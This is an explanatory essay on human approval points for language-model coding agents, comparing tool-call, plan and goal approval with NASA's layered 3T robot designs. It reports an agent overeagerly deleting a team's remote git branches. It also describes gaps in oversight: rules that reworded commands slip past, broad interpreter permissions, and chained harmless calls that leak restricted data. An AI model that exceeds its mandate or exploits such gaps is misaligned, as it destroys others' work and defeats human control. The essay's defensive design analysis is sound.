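# Where people should approve the work of language-model agents: tool calls, plans or goals, and what layered robots can teach

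## Goals, plans, tool calls and the places where a person can approve them

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it judges the task done. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are agents for software work that read files, run commands and edit programs. Their actions can change things that other people depend on, so most products include gates, points where the work pauses for a person to approve it. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the software that developers build around language models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) judge full autonomy "rarely appropriate" for agents in real use. They think designers should decide where to put the gates and how much freedom to give the agent between them.

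Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center faced this question in the 1990s. They built robots with separate programs for planning, sequencing tasks and moment-to-moment control, and had to decide at which of these a person should be able to step in.

### Once round the loop

A run begins with a goal, which is what the person asks for and any limits on how the agent may do it. "Fix the failing tests, but leave the database alone" is a goal with one limit. The goal becomes part of the context, which is all the text the model receives. The context also includes standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the session.

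Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models describes a cycle in which the model responds to the context with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is one structured request to act, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model only writes the request. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call, enforces permissions, stores the state of the session and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again, and the cycle ends when it responds without a tool call. GitHub describes its command-line agent in much the same way, and adds that on every pass the model sees the full history, including all earlier calls and their results.

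In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass, and on the fourth it reports the fix in a sentence. A harder request can take dozens of tool calls. Unless the developer caps the number of turns or the money spent, the loop runs until the model stops on its own.

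The model does not write a plan in any of those four turns. A plan is the agent's written statement of the steps it intends to take, and the loop works without one. When the agent does write a plan, the text is added to the rest of the context. Zhou and colleagues distinguish designs in which a single model mixes reasoning with action from those in which a planning agent breaks the goal into steps and hands them to other agents.

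The context has a limited size, so what a person approves early in a session may not stay in it. When the context is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. These could include a restriction that the user stated only once, at the start of a long job. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness includes in every request.

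Usage of the word "harness" varies. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* treats "agent" and "harness" as near synonyms. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw firmer lines. They argue that any claim about an agent is really a claim about a configured system,

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the system acts and U the person or institution that delegates the task. Authority comes from U and passes through H. A strong model may have no permission to do anything, while a weak one may hold broad credentials, so the skill of M does not settle how much an agent may do unasked. Zhu and Cai also keep the people whom the agent's actions affect apart from U, since those people may never have delegated anything.

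### Approval, monitoring and review

An approval point is a place where the agent's work stops until a person accepts, rejects or changes what the agent proposes. The harness can stop a tool call because every call passes through it before it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the simplest arrangement, Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.

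Refusing a tool call does not end the run. The model receives the rejection in place of the call's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. The person who refused may therefore soon face another request.

Approval happens before the act, monitoring means watching the work as it happens with the chance to interrupt it, and review means examining it afterwards. In *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*, Schreckenghost (1999) designed displays for the supervisors of automated space systems and found that monitoring and review need different tools. Monitoring needed alarms and a live view of the task, while for review she provided logs and plots of past data so that a supervisor could trace which commands and conditions had led to a fault. She listed intervention separately, where a person might correct the control software's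 memory or carry out one of its tasks by hand.

When nobody is paying attention, work waits at an approval point but goes ahead under monitoring or review, where a person can only interrupt it or repair the damage. Review is often enough when the damage is easy to repair. In the setting described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second model checks tool calls in place of a person, but edits to files inside the user's project skip even that check because version control software, which records every change, lets people inspect them later. If an act takes a second and can't be reversed, monitoring also comes too late, unless the person was already suspicious.

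### The three layers of a robot

A person can approve a goal, a plan or a single tool call, and the software of 1990s robots was divided in a roughly similar way. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes an architecture called 3T, for its three tiers. A planner turned a high-level goal into a partly ordered list of steps. A sequencer turned each step into stored procedures and switched the right skills on and off. A skill was a small control program that reached or maintained one state of the world, such as a closed grip. In architectures of this family, the layers ran as separate computational processes (Gat, *On Three-Layer Architectures*, 1998). The designers let people intervene at each layer for two reasons given in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and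 colleagues, 1998). Nobody could predict what a mission would encounter, and a crew would want to take control in whatever detail the situation required while having to do so as little as possible. An agent built on a single model lacks these divisions, because the same model writes the plan, picks the tool call and judges whether a step is done, and only the harness is separate from it.

### One request seen from three places

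*How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes several examples adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one that illustrates the three places, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete the matches.

In git, a version-control program, a branch is a named line of work on a body of code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines, and teams share remote branches on a server. Deleting a local branch affects only one person's workspace, but deleting a remote branch removes it for the whole team and may destroy work that exists nowhere else. Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking the deletion: the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

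Suppose first that the reviewer approves the goal. The reviewer, usually the person who just typed it, reads four words that look fine. But it is unclear whether "branches" includes those on the server, whether "old" means not changed recently or already merged, and whether "clean up" means delete or archive. People rarely notice such gaps in their own instructions because they already know what they meant. A limit such as "only on my machine" would have prevented the misreading that mattered here, but the user would have had to foresee that misreading to add the limit.

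Anthropic's account mentions no plan. If the agent had written one, the steps might have been to list the branches on the remote server, select those whose names match the pattern for finished work, and delete them. A user who meant local branches could catch the error in the first step, before the agent had done anything. "Identify stale branches and remove them" describes the same intention but omits the word "remote", which would have revealed the mistake. Even the more detailed plan would contain no branch names if the agent wrote it before listing the branches, so the reviewer could not tell whether the pattern would also match a colleague's unfinished work. An agent that listed the branches first could include their names in the plan. How useful a plan is to review therefore depends on how much the agent has found out before writing it.

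A reviewer approving tool calls would see the listing first. It changes nothing, so there is no reason to refuse it, although an attentive user might notice that it concerns the remote server. The delete comes next, and it is the most exact form the proposal takes. Zhu and Cai note that a typed call to a programming interface contains a named operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can authenticate the caller, check the request against a fixed format and record it. A shell command is less structured. It may name every branch, or it may contain only a pattern, in which case the reviewer has to work out which branches the pattern selects.

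A tool call also doesn't show the reason for it. A clear command to delete thirty named branches is correct if the user wanted them gone and a disaster if not, and a reviewer can't tell which from the command alone. Anthropic found this problem with its automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks calls in place of a person. A version that read only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic adopted a version that reads the user's messages as well as the calls. Human reviewers also need to know the user's goal, and when the prompt shows only a command, they have to remember the goal themselves.

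Some errors would get past a person who reviewed the goal, the plan and the tool call. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking someone else's branch for its own. The remote deletion could have been either. If it was a mistake about ownership, the mistake would appear in the plan as a fact, and a reviewer who did not know whose branches they were would have no reason to doubt it. The colleague who did know would not have been asked, because the approval prompt goes to the user. In Zhu and Cai's terms, the colleague is an affected person outside the system.

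### Four answers

Where, then, should an agent stop and wait for a person?

One option is for a person to approve each tool call, or at least each call that changes something. The reviewer then judges the exact action before it takes effect. But the agent may have to stop often, because a single request can produce dozens of calls. People who see many prompts also tend to look at them less closely, a decline that Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

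Another option is to ask a person to approve the plan. The person then reads one document that covers the whole course of the work, while it is still easy to change. This makes it important that the agent's later actions follow the plan. In the three-layer robots, a separate sequencer linked the plan to the actions.

A person could also approve only the goal and its limits, and leave the agent free within them. In the branch case, the person would have set a rule beforehand that the agent may not delete anything on the shared server. If the harness enforces this rule, it holds whatever the model plans or forgets, but it covers only the actions someone thought to forbid.

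The remaining answer is to require approval based on an action's consequences, whatever its level. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that run freely under normal conditions and halt for a person when an action is irreversible or touches sensitive data. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction, though an automated reviewer does most of the checking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans and describes the reviewer as aiming to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Under such a rule, the agent would have listed the branches without a prompt and stopped for approval only before the deletion.

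## How layered robots let people intervene at each level

In 3T, the planner worked from a list of tasks, the sequencer from stored procedures, and the skills from target positions and sensor readings, all describing the same job. To change what the robot did, a person had to change one of these descriptions, so the division into layers largely determined where people could intervene.

### One task from goal to motion

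*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) explains the architecture using the example of a repair robot on a space station. The robot has routine maintenance to do, and a human supervisor adds inspections and repairs at several sites. The planner combines all of these into one list of tasks. At one site, the robot has to navigate to a camera mount, attach itself, unload a repaired camera and detach.

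The planner gets its instructions for flying and gripping from a library of Reactive Action Packages (RAPs), procedures that programmers have written for the robot's routine tasks. Each RAP includes a condition that will be true once the RAP has succeeded, and the planner picks one whose condition matches the effect it needs. To begin work at the camera site, it picks a RAP for navigation.

The sequencer breaks this RAP into smaller ones until it reaches primitive actions, which switch on skills directly. Where a RAP offers several methods, the sequencer chooses one based on what its memory holds about the situation. For example, the RAP for attaching to a spacecraft has two methods. Both begin with an approach, but one ends with a magnet, for hulls that contain iron, and the other with a gripper. The sequencer also switches on event monitors, which only report when some condition holds.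 On the way to the camera site, a monitor checks whether the end of the docking arm has come close enough. When it has, the sequencer records the arrival in its memory and ends the RAP. The planner then marks the task complete and issues the next one.

A skill keeps recalculating its output from its latest inputs while it is on. To grasp a handle, a robot might use one skill to track the handle by camera, another to move the hand towards it and a third to close the gripper on contact. The planner runs through its cycle in seconds or tens of seconds, the sequencer in tenths of a second and skills in milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each motor correction. A person can approve a task or a procedure before it starts, but at the level of skills they can in practice only steer the robot or stop it.

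Failures passed up through the layers. In a simulation of the repair robot, users could break an arm joint, a gripper or an attachment point while the plan was running. If an attachment point failed, the sequencer tried another from a list, and the planner dropped the next move if the new point also gave access to the next item. If the right arm failed, the sequencer used the left and the planner reassigned later tasks. After enough failures, the planner abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock. The robot could therefore act differently from the plan a supervisor had read.

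When Bonasso and colleagues decided which layer a routine belonged in, one of their criteria was whether an operator would need to change it during a run. If so, they put it in the sequencer or the planner, which interpreted descriptions that a person could edit. Programmers had to fix the possible connections between skills in advance and usually compiled them, so a routine placed among the skills for speed was much harder for an operator to change.

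### Five kinds of control

Kortenkamp and colleagues described a scale of human control, from a fully autonomous robot to one with no autonomy, and matched each kind of control to a part of 3T.

| Kind of control | What the person does | Where the person enters |
|---|---|---|
| Teaming | Gives the robot goals, as with any other member of the team | Planner |
| Supervisory | Watches constantly, and can stop the robot or rearrange its tasks | Sequencer |
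| Traded | Takes complete control for a difficult subtask or a rescue, then gives it back | Sequencer and skills |
| Guided | Directs the robot throughout, while it avoids obstacles or grasps by itself | Skills |
| Teleoperation | Controls every movement remotely | Motors, bypassing all three layers |

The lower the level at which people intervene, the more of the work they have to do. They can give a goal and then turn to other things, but they can do little else while teleoperating an arm. Guidance needed few changes to the software because a skill that moves an arm while avoiding obstacles works the same way whether its target position comes from another skill or from a person.

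None of the five is quite the same as approval. Supervision comes closest, but it is a form of monitoring. Kortenkamp and colleagues added a stop for authorization only when they built traded control, the one kind on the scale they had seriously developed by 1997.

### Asking before every primitive action

Their software had three levels of autonomy, which determined which decisions the robot made alone and which went to a person. At the autonomous level, the robot did the whole task. At the teleoperated level, the person performed each action, but the sequencer still chose the steps and tracked the person's progress. At the semi-autonomous level, which Kortenkamp and colleagues thought perhaps the most useful, the robot stopped before each primitive action and asked whether it or the person should do it. The person could answer for that action alone, or for the rest of the task by choosing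 "robot takes over" or "human takes over".

They illustrate this with a simulated space station where a robot has to pick up a light and stow it in a pouch. The user wants to control the gripper for the first half of the job and selects the semi-autonomous setting. The robot's left arm is already at the light, so the sequencer works down to the grasp and prompts the user to choose who should do it. The user chooses to do it but commands the right arm by mistake, which closes on a fire extinguisher. The sequencer is waiting for a signal that the left arm has grasped something, so it does not continue until the user sees the error and closes the left arm. At the next primitive action, a movement of the arm, the user chooses "robot takes over". With the extinguisher still in its right hand, the robot stows the light without further prompts.

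A coding agent that asks before each tool call lets the user decide whether an action should happen at all. The semi-autonomous robot also asked before acting, but only about who should perform the grasp, and every available answer led to the same grasp. A user who thought the grasp was a mistake could keep the robot waiting by not answering, but had to change the task to get anything else done. The choice made sense when the stored procedure was reliable and the doubt was about whether the robot could carry out one part of it.

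The screen also gave context for the robot's questions. In the semi-autonomous setting, it showed the sequencer's agenda so that the user could see which task an action belonged to. The autonomous setting hid the agenda unless the user asked for it. The teleoperated setting showed the agenda and each update to the robot's memory, because a person doing the work by hand needed to know the most about it.

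Answering a question before every primitive action soon becomes tedious. In the example, one grasp and one arm movement produced two questions, and Bonasso and colleagues describe a manipulator project in which unloading a single item meant unfastening bolts and changing tools two or three times. From their first implementations, Kortenkamp and colleagues concluded that the sequencer must let people select groups of tasks to run autonomously, without repeated queries at each step. They also wanted people to be able to insert breakpoints into an autonomous sequence, where the sequencer would stop and prompt them to decide whether to change the level of autonomy.

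The answer "robot takes over" hands the robot the whole rest of the task. Grouping and breakpoints would let a person hand over less. The robot resumes its questions when a group of steps ends, and a breakpoint lets it run until a chosen place, where the person makes the decision. In the job with the light, a user could have grouped all the arm movements and put a breakpoint before the robot let go of anything. The person has to know the procedure well enough to identify the doubtful step in advance. Stored procedures make that feasible because the steps exist before the run begins.

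Kortenkamp and colleagues also required the sequencer to let both the planner and the user change the level of autonomy, even in the middle of a sequence. When a sequence fails, the software should recognise the failure and ask a person to intervene, which adds unscheduled requests. The remaining requirements concern how the robot catches up with what a person has done. All of these requirements, including grouping and breakpoints, were conclusions about what the software would need. The paper does not count the questions users faced or test whether grouping made them easier to tolerate.

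### Editing a plan before the run

Two years later the group had a system in which a person worked on the plan as well. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* (Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, 1999) describes a robot arm that maintains a mock experiment bay called the TaskBoard. A shielding blanket, which only a human can remove, lies over a hard cover held by two bolts. The bay contains a battery to exchange, two more bolts to tighten and a set of crystals. The robot has to hold each finished crystal up to a camera so that a human expert can decide whether to put it back or replace it.

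The user first chooses tasks from a menu. The planner then builds and displays a plan that gives each task a start time, an end time and a default assignment to the robot or a human. The user can change who does a task or when, then press "Replan". The planner treats the changes as new constraints and displays a new plan. This repeats until the user is satisfied and presses "Go", and the planner then sends the first task to the sequencer.

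This lets the user correct the part of a plan that looks wrong instead of only approving or rejecting the whole, and the planner works out how the correction affects the rest. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted the planner to follow the user's wishes as far as it could without violating hard constraints, because a hazardous environment requires safety precautions that nobody can edit out of the plan. An astronaut could move a task to suit the day's work and rely on the planner to keep to the precautions the programmers had encoded.

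Decisions about the plan also affected how often the robot asked questions later. By default, each primitive action in the TaskBoard system was semi-autonomous, so the system queried the user every time. But if a higher-level task was assigned to the robot, the actions below it became autonomous, and if it was assigned to a human, they became teleoperated. One choice in the plan could therefore replace several queries during the run, which is close to the grouping that the 1997 project had called for. The system did not ask about tasks that only a human or only the robot could physically do, such as removing the blanket.

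The user could still intervene after pressing "Go". A checklist showed which actions were finished, running or pending, and compared the predicted state of the world with the actual one. At any point the user could switch to manual control. The sequencer would then stop its current work safely, and the user could move a wireframe model of the arm to a new position on the screen before sending the real arm there. The software still kept the arm within its joint limits. Kortenkamp and colleagues give three reasons a user might take over: the arm has gone to the wrong place without the software detecting it, the robot lacks the sensing to find an object, or the user wants practice.

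The TaskBoard interface let people edit only agents and times. In *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* (2000), Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues proposed that crews far from Earth also be able to put off a goal, reorder tasks that could run in parallel, override a constraint for an unusual situation and change the resources the planner counted on. They also wanted some decisions to stay open after the plan was made. For instance, the planner might set a time window for a task and let a person start it when conditions looked right. This would suit tasks whose starting conditions are hard to specify in advance, and it would put an approval point inside an approved plan. The software to support this was still in development.

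### Designed to run alone

The group had been adding such controls to one machine after another since about 1994. In 1999 Peter Bonasso, one of 3T's designers, said that one principle seemed to unite this work: engineers should design the machine and its control architecture for full autonomy, then relax that autonomy at each level, starting with the highest.

Designing a robot for full autonomy makes it easier for people to intervene, because a robot that can work alone must already have monitors that detect whether each step has succeeded. The same monitors can follow a person who performs the step by hand, as the sequencer did when it waited for the left arm to grasp the light. Designers who began with a remote-controlled tool would have to add these checks later. Starting with full autonomy also means that people first get a say over goals and plans, where one decision covers a good deal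 of work, and take over lower layers only when that is not enough. This order suits the aim of Dorais and colleagues that a crew should be able to step in anywhere but seldom have to.

They describe one system that came near to this aim. In 1997 four people lived for 91 days in a sealed chamber at the Johnson Space Center, where growing wheat converted part of their carbon dioxide into oxygen. For 73 of those days, 3T controlled the flow of gas between the crew, the plants and an incinerator. The designers built the software so that a person could replace any tier. Either the planner or an engineer could choose the control strategy, and either the sequencer or an engineer could order the actions that carried it out. An engineer could also take over the transfer of a single gas and leave the rest of the system running. During manual control, the software did not overwrite the engineer's commands.

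Schreckenghost lists the situations in that test where people needed to step in: events the software could not control or that were new to it, missing instruments, safety, and cases where the user preferred different tactics. Of these, only safety is about preventing harm. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe one occasion when the engineers had an unexpected chance to try new control methods for an air fan in the plant chamber, and did so without shutting down the automation. An approval prompt would not have helped them, because they wanted the system to do something it would never have proposed.

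### The evidence behind these designs

These engineers mostly published working demonstrations and the lessons they drew from building them. By 1997 Kortenkamp and colleagues had a simulated space station and a coming project with the Space Shuttle's robot arm, both confined to the sequencing layer. They had not yet begun to apply the planner to traded control. Some earlier 3T robots had no planner, including one that searched for people by the colour of their shirts. The upper end of the five-step scale was therefore largely a design when they published it. The TaskBoard added a working planner and a real arm, but Kortenkamp and colleagues report no measurements of errors, time or workload. They also assumed that users would have significant training on the interface, the arm and the tasks.

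The life-support test did produce figures on engineers' time. In earlier tests, according to Dorais and colleagues, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the workstation that controlled life support, or at least 112 hours a week. When 3T ran the gas transfer system, the work took 18 to 20 hours a week. That included six to eight hours of weekly shift work, six hours for each incineration, every four days, and three hours for each harvest, every 16 to 20 days. The comparison is loose because the older figure seems to cover more equipment than gas transfer alone. It also covers the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the planner and how much from the sequencer, or whether engineers intervened more effectively at one than at the other.

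In the spring of 1997, astronauts trained on the Shuttle's arm saw 3T demonstrated on a simulator in its autonomous, semi-autonomous and teleoperated modes. They generally liked it, but the Shuttle's electronics could not yet support autonomous operation. They therefore asked the team to develop the teleoperated version first, in which the software tracks a procedure while a person carries out every action. Their choice had more to do with the Shuttle's limits than with the merits of the three modes.

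*Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, a 2008 paper by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, comes closest to a test of different levels. It applied adjustable autonomy to the written procedures that crews and flight controllers follow. A person could mark a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction as manual, automated or subject to consent, and anything left unmarked took the setting of the level above it. When consent was required, the software requested approval before acting, much like a modern permission prompt. If the person refused, the procedure stopped, whereas a language-model agent typically tries another way. Schreckenghost and colleagues thought consent could also help in remote work with a robot, because the request would draw a person's attention back to the task when it was worth checking that the last action had succeeded.

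They also expected crews to begin with mostly manual procedures and automate more steps as their experience and trust grew, whereas Bonasso's principle might suggest starting at the opposite end. The two approaches still agree about how to build the system, because procedure writers included both a manual and an automated method wherever they could. Switching between the two methods then required no rewriting, and so no new certification.

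To try this out, Schreckenghost and colleagues simulated a tripped power switch on the International Space Station and ran the repair procedure twice. In the first run a person carried out all sixteen steps, and in the second the software carried out eight of them. The second run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to search for the right display before reading a value or sending a command, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Neither run tested the consent setting. In a second trial, meant to show that human and robot actions could alternate in one procedure, they wrote sixteen procedures for supervising a humanoid robot and had evaluated five by publication. They did not compare consent given once for a whole procedure with consent given for each step or each instruction.

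## The case for approving individual tool calls

A language-model agent changes nothing outside its own context until the harness runs a tool call, so a bad plan or mistaken reasoning does no damage before then. A person who decides which calls may run therefore controls what the agent does to files, databases and other people's inboxes, without needing to know the model's plan.

A required approval stops a tool call whether or not the model cooperates. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, but the harness enforces the permission rules, so an agent that has lost track of a restriction still has to wait for approval.

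A tool call is also more exact than a plan, as in the case of the old branches. Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, the guide to a toolkit for building agents into web applications, describes an experimental option that ties an approval to one tool, one call and one set of arguments. If any of these changes, the approval is no longer valid. Approval of a plan can't be this specific, because most of the arguments don't exist when the agent writes the plan.

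Refusing a call takes little effort and can correct a request that was too broad. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, a guide to another platform for agents, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete all test data from a database. The agent proposes a command that would empty the table. The reviewer refuses, explaining that only records older than 30 days should be deleted. The agent adds that condition to the command, and the harness stops again so that the reviewer can check the new version.

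### How a call stops and resumes

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a framework for building agents, follows a request to archive old orders and then delete them. In one turn the model writes three calls: one reads data, one writes an archive file and one deletes every order from before 2025. The harness checks each call against the developer's policy. The policy allows reads, so the first call runs at once. The other two need approval, so the harness suspends them, saves the state of the run and sends the reviewer each tool's name and arguments. When the reviewer answers, the harness loads the saved state, carries out the decision and adds the outcome to the context as the result of the call. The model then continues.

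The reviewer doesn't have to be at the screen, because the harness has saved the run's state. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the guide to its developer toolkit, explains how to store a paused run and resume it later, even after shutting down the program that started it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* allows for waits of months. In its expense-claim example, the software sends a reminder after four hours, refers the claim to a manager after a day and stops waiting after a week.

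A policy can also depend on a call's arguments. In Vercel's example, payments above 1,000 go to a person for approval, smaller ones from an administrator run without a prompt, and the harness refuses any payment requested by someone who isn't an administrator. LangChain shows a rule that pauses the agent only when it tries to write outside its workspace folder. Developers have to write such rules carefully, because LangChain's harness applies the rule again when the run resumes. LangChain warns that if the result is different the second time, the call may run even though the reviewer rejected it.

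LangChain gives the reviewer four possible answers.

| Answer | What the harness does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the call as written | The tool's result |
| Edit | Runs the call with the reviewer's arguments | The result, after a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
| Reject | Skips the call | An error, with the reviewer's reason |
| Respond | Skips the call | The reviewer's message, as a successful result |

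Editing a call is the quickest way to fix a wrong file name or recipient, but the model's own message in the context still contains the original call. The model is therefore given a note saying that the change was deliberate and that it should not issue the original again. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, since a large one may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. OpenAI describes only approval and rejection, so a reviewer who wants different arguments has to reject the call, give a reason and wait for a new one. That takes another turn, but the call that runs then matches the one in the model's context.

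A model can use a rejection to correct its approach only if the reviewer includes a reason. If the reviewer gives none, LangChain sends a standard message telling the model not to retry the call unless the user asks. Claude Code stops the turn when a user refuses without a comment and continues when the user adds one. Users can also attach a comment to an approval, but Anthropic notes that the model receives it after the action has run, so a condition such as "only the local copies" would arrive too late.

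The fourth answer, respond, is for tools used only to ask the user a question. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would then proceed as if the action had succeeded.

### Permission that outlasts the call

People soon tire of approving the same harmless command, so most harnesses let them give a standing permission. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with `npm test`, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`. Claude Code saves this answer for shell commands as a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same repository, but permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. In OpenAI's developer toolkit, a reviewer can give a broader permission by approving every further use of a tool for the rest of a run.

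Under a standing permission, the person approves a description of calls that the model has not yet written. Those calls lose the benefit of having their exact arguments reviewed, so safety depends on how much the description covers. For example, a rule allowing commands that begin with `git log` only lets the model display a project's history, but a rule allowing everything that begins with `git` also lets it delete a colleague's branch from the server.

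A rule that allows Python commands permits nearly anything the user's account can do, because Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives. After the word "python", the model can supply its own program, which may delete files, change settings or send data over the network. Anthropic considers such rules, which are common among its users, "essentially equivalent" to allowing any shell command. The same problem arises with tools that start other programs inside a prepared environment. For these, Anthropic advises users to write rules that name both the tool and the command it will start.

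Harnesses limit this in several ways. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Its rules that always ask or always refuse override even narrowly worded permissions. Codex also has rules that allow, ask or refuse, and it applies the strictest one that matches. It can suggest a rule based on the opening words of a command, and OpenAI tells users to check the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

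A standing permission removes calls from review. Developers who use Anthropic's toolkit can write a function to review tool calls, but if they have put a tool on the list of allowed tools, Anthropic's harness generally approves its calls without running the function. Rules for shell commands match text, so a command written differently can have the same effect without matching the rule. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule against a command is not a security boundary. For a firm limit, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.

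### Commands that the reviewer cannot interpret

A reviewer may see the exact command and still not know what it will do. In Letta's example, the command to empty the table of test data is short and easy to read. But the number of records, 1,234, appears only in the result, after someone has approved the deletion, so a reviewer who expected fifty would have had no warning.

Longer commands are harder to review, and the harness tends to send the hardest ones to a person. Claude Code runs many read-only commands without approval, but it requests approval when it can't fully analyse a command. In Manual mode, it always requests approval for commands longer than 10,000 characters. Requesting approval is the cautious choice for the software, but few people could read such a command properly in the middle of other work.

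One remedy is to show the reviewer the effect of the command. For a deletion, the harness could first count or list the matching records, which would have revealed the 1,234. Letta's example of a good refusal is an instruction to check the data with a read-only query before deleting anything. The risk of some commands depends on information that isn't in the command. Anthropic points out that uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. Its automated reviewer now checks the destination. It also receives the current state of the repository before judging a command that could discard unsaved work. A prompt for a human reviewer could include the same facts.

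Developers can also replace the raw arguments with a plain description, but then they decide what the reviewer will see. In an example from LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the description of an email gives the recipient and subject but not the message. A reviewer who saw only that description would approve the email without having read it. Cloudflare advises developers to show what an action will do and include all of its arguments, which avoids this omission but makes the approval prompt longer.

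A reviewer who sees a tool call may not see all of its effects. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks spread over several steps, notes that the harness can show a proposed call without ever observing the effects that a remote service or a later process creates. A call that starts an automatic software release looks the same whether the release will work or fail. To judge such calls, the reviewer has to know the system that carries them out.

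### Calls that do harm only in combination

Approving calls one at a time can also miss harm that no single call contains. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studied whether models that behave safely in text also avoid forbidden tool calls. It gives the example of a model that queries a list of patients and then a database of medications. Neither query is forbidden, but together they let the model work out restricted information. The study checked each call separately, so it did not cover such combinations. It cites earlier work in which attacks that combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

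Unlike a rule that checks each call in isolation, a person can remember earlier prompts. But they can remember only what they saw, and policies often let reads run without a prompt. In the medical example, both calls are reads, so the reviewer might see neither. If the model then puts the restricted information in its written answer, approval of tool calls can't stop the disclosure, because the answer isn't a tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a separate automatic check that developers can use on the agent's final output.

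In the request to archive and delete old orders, writing the file is harmless and the user wants the deletion, but deleting is safe only if the archive is complete. LangChain's newer mode, which it recommends for new agents, sends a separate approval request for each call. The reviewer can approve the archive and check the file while the deletion waits. This works because the reviewer can see both calls before either has run.

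Some harnesses go further and treat a chain of actions as one. When an agent joins several shell commands in one line, Claude Code checks each one and stops the whole line if a rule requires approval for any of them. In OpenAI's toolkit, an agent operating a computer screen can submit several actions together, such as moving the pointer and clicking, and one approval can cover them all. A reviewer can understand a click more easily when the request also shows where the pointer will be.

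Cloudflare handles longer chains, in which the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls. The harness runs the program until it reaches a call that needs approval. Once the reviewer approves, the harness restarts the program, takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, makes the approved call and continues. A developer could show the program alongside the waiting call, so the reviewer could also see the next steps.

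Grouping steps helps only if the model has written them together. An agent usually chooses each call after reading the previous call's result, so when a reviewer has to approve a call, there may be no sequence of steps to show. Asking the agent to write out its remaining steps would mean asking for a plan.

Rules can take account of past calls instead. Vercel lets a developer's policy read the messages that led to a call, so a policy could require approval for a medication query that follows a query for patients' names. But someone has to anticipate the combination. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the model a compact internal summary of the signs of risk so far before it writes its next action, so that the model itself can end the run. This could catch combinations nobody had listed, but it relies on the model's judgement, and a main reason for putting the stop in the harness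 was to avoid relying on that judgement.

### Who still recommends it, and for what

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It also finds that the major platforms have independently arrived at the same basic design, in which an agent pauses before consequential actions and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Among the platforms, Letta suggests requiring approval for database changes, file deletions, messages, changes to system settings and calls that cost money, while Cloudflare advises requiring it only for actions with meaningful consequences.

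OpenAI asks for closer checking in authorised cybersecurity work, where a client has agreed in writing to what a tester may do. Before every sensitive call runs, it wants developers to have the target, action, arguments, identity in use and time checked against the agreed scope. Software or a separate reviewer can do most of this, but a person should decide ambiguous or high-risk cases. If the review takes too long or becomes unavailable, the call should not run.

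Anthropic goes furthest towards personal review of each action, but only for a narrow class of work. When it announced in August 2026 that an automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code, it still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. It explained that the automated reviewer relies on classification and so can't eliminate risk.

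## The case for approving plans

If an agent's plan includes queries for both patients' names and their medications, the reviewer sees the two together before either runs. A plan can also reveal an omission, such as a missing backup. Omissions are easier to spot in a list of steps than in a series of approval prompts, because a call the agent never makes doesn't trigger a prompt.

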